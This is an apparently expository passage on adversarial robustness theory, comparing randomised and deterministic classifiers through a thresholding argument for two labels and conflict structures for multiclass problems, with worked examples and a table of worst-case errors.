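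For an example with label 0, the mixture's worst-case loss is G, the highest value of g within the adversary's reach. A threshold rule can fail only if t is below G, which happens with probability G when t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to an example with label 1, using the lowest value of g within reach. Averaging over the data proves the claim. At least one threshold does no worse than the average over thresholds, and a mixture of M equally weighted classifiers gives at most M different rules to check.

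In the example with three lighter points, the even mixture has a worst-case error of 1/4. A rule that predicts 1 only when both classifiers do has a worst-case error of at most 1/6. The adversary can fool this rule on a point with label 0 only by fooling both classifiers with the same move, which is possible on at most one of the three points.

Thresholding works here because the adversary's most harmful move is the same for every threshold. The adversary pushes g as far as possible in the wrong direction, and the example weights stay fixed. Under reweighting, the adversary can choose different weights for each threshold, which is why thresholding failed for noisy labels under a chi-squared ball.

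The theorem does not contradict that of Pinot and colleagues, whose adversary incurs a penalty for each attack. Mixtures can still beat a restricted base class, because that class may not contain the threshold rule. If the regions where the base classifiers predict 1 are closed under union and intersection, the class contains every threshold rule, and no finite mixture can help. Thresholds on a line have this closure property, but linear classifiers in a plane do not.

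The same reasoning applies to classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. For any such classifier with two labels, some deterministic rule is at least as robust. This rule compares the probability of label 1 under the noise with a suitable threshold. Randomised smoothing, a popular defence, uses a threshold of one half, which may not be the best choice.

### More than two labels

With three or more labels, the adversary can push a prediction towards several wrong answers, and one threshold no longer captures all of them. Suppose three equally common examples with different labels are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and the adversary can move each input by up to 1. The adversary can move any two of the inputs to a common point, but not all three.

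A deterministic classifier gives each common point a single label, so it can protect at most one of the three examples, and its worst-case error is at least 66.7%. A randomised classifier can choose between the two relevant labels with equal probability wherever the adversary can move two inputs to the same point, which limits the error on every example to 50%. This comparison covers all possible classifiers, so a richer base class would not close the gap.

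*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method for finite datasets. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and the adversary can move both inputs to the same point. A deterministic classifier can withstand the adversary only on a set of examples in which no two conflict. A randomised classifier is right on each example with some probability, and these probabilities can sum to at most 1 over any group of differently labelled examples that the adversary can move to a single point. Linear programming finds the best randomised solution efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is a hard combinatorial problem in general.

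| Equally common examples, all with different labels | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error |
|---|---|---|
| Three, every pair in conflict | 66.7% | 50% |
| Five in a ring, each in conflict with its two neighbours | 60% | 50% |
| Ten, every pair in conflict | 90% | 50% |

In the first and last rows, no point is within reach of more than two examples. With K examples arranged this way, randomising lowers the worst-case error by 1/2 − 1/K, which approaches 50 percentage points as K grows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct datasets in which many examples share each label and the gain is close to 50 percentage points.

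They show that randomising can help only if the conflicts contain at least one of three structures. The first is a ring of examples, odd in number and at least five, in which only neighbours conflict. The second is a ring of the same kind in which all pairs except neighbours conflict. The third is a group in which the adversary can move any two examples to the same input, but not the whole group. This third structure is impossible if the adversary's limit applies to each pixel separately, because each example can then move only within a box, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. With two labels, none of the three can occur, which agrees with the thresholding theorem.

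These structures are necessary but not sufficient, because the weights of the examples also matter. Deciding whether the gain reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist. The extension to continuous distributions is open.

The 50-point gain does not predict the gain for image classifiers, because it requires data with so many conflicts that even the best randomised classifier is wrong half the time. If no two examples with different labels conflict, some deterministic classifier has a worst-case error of zero, and any gain from mixing trained networks must come from the limits of the base class or the training method.
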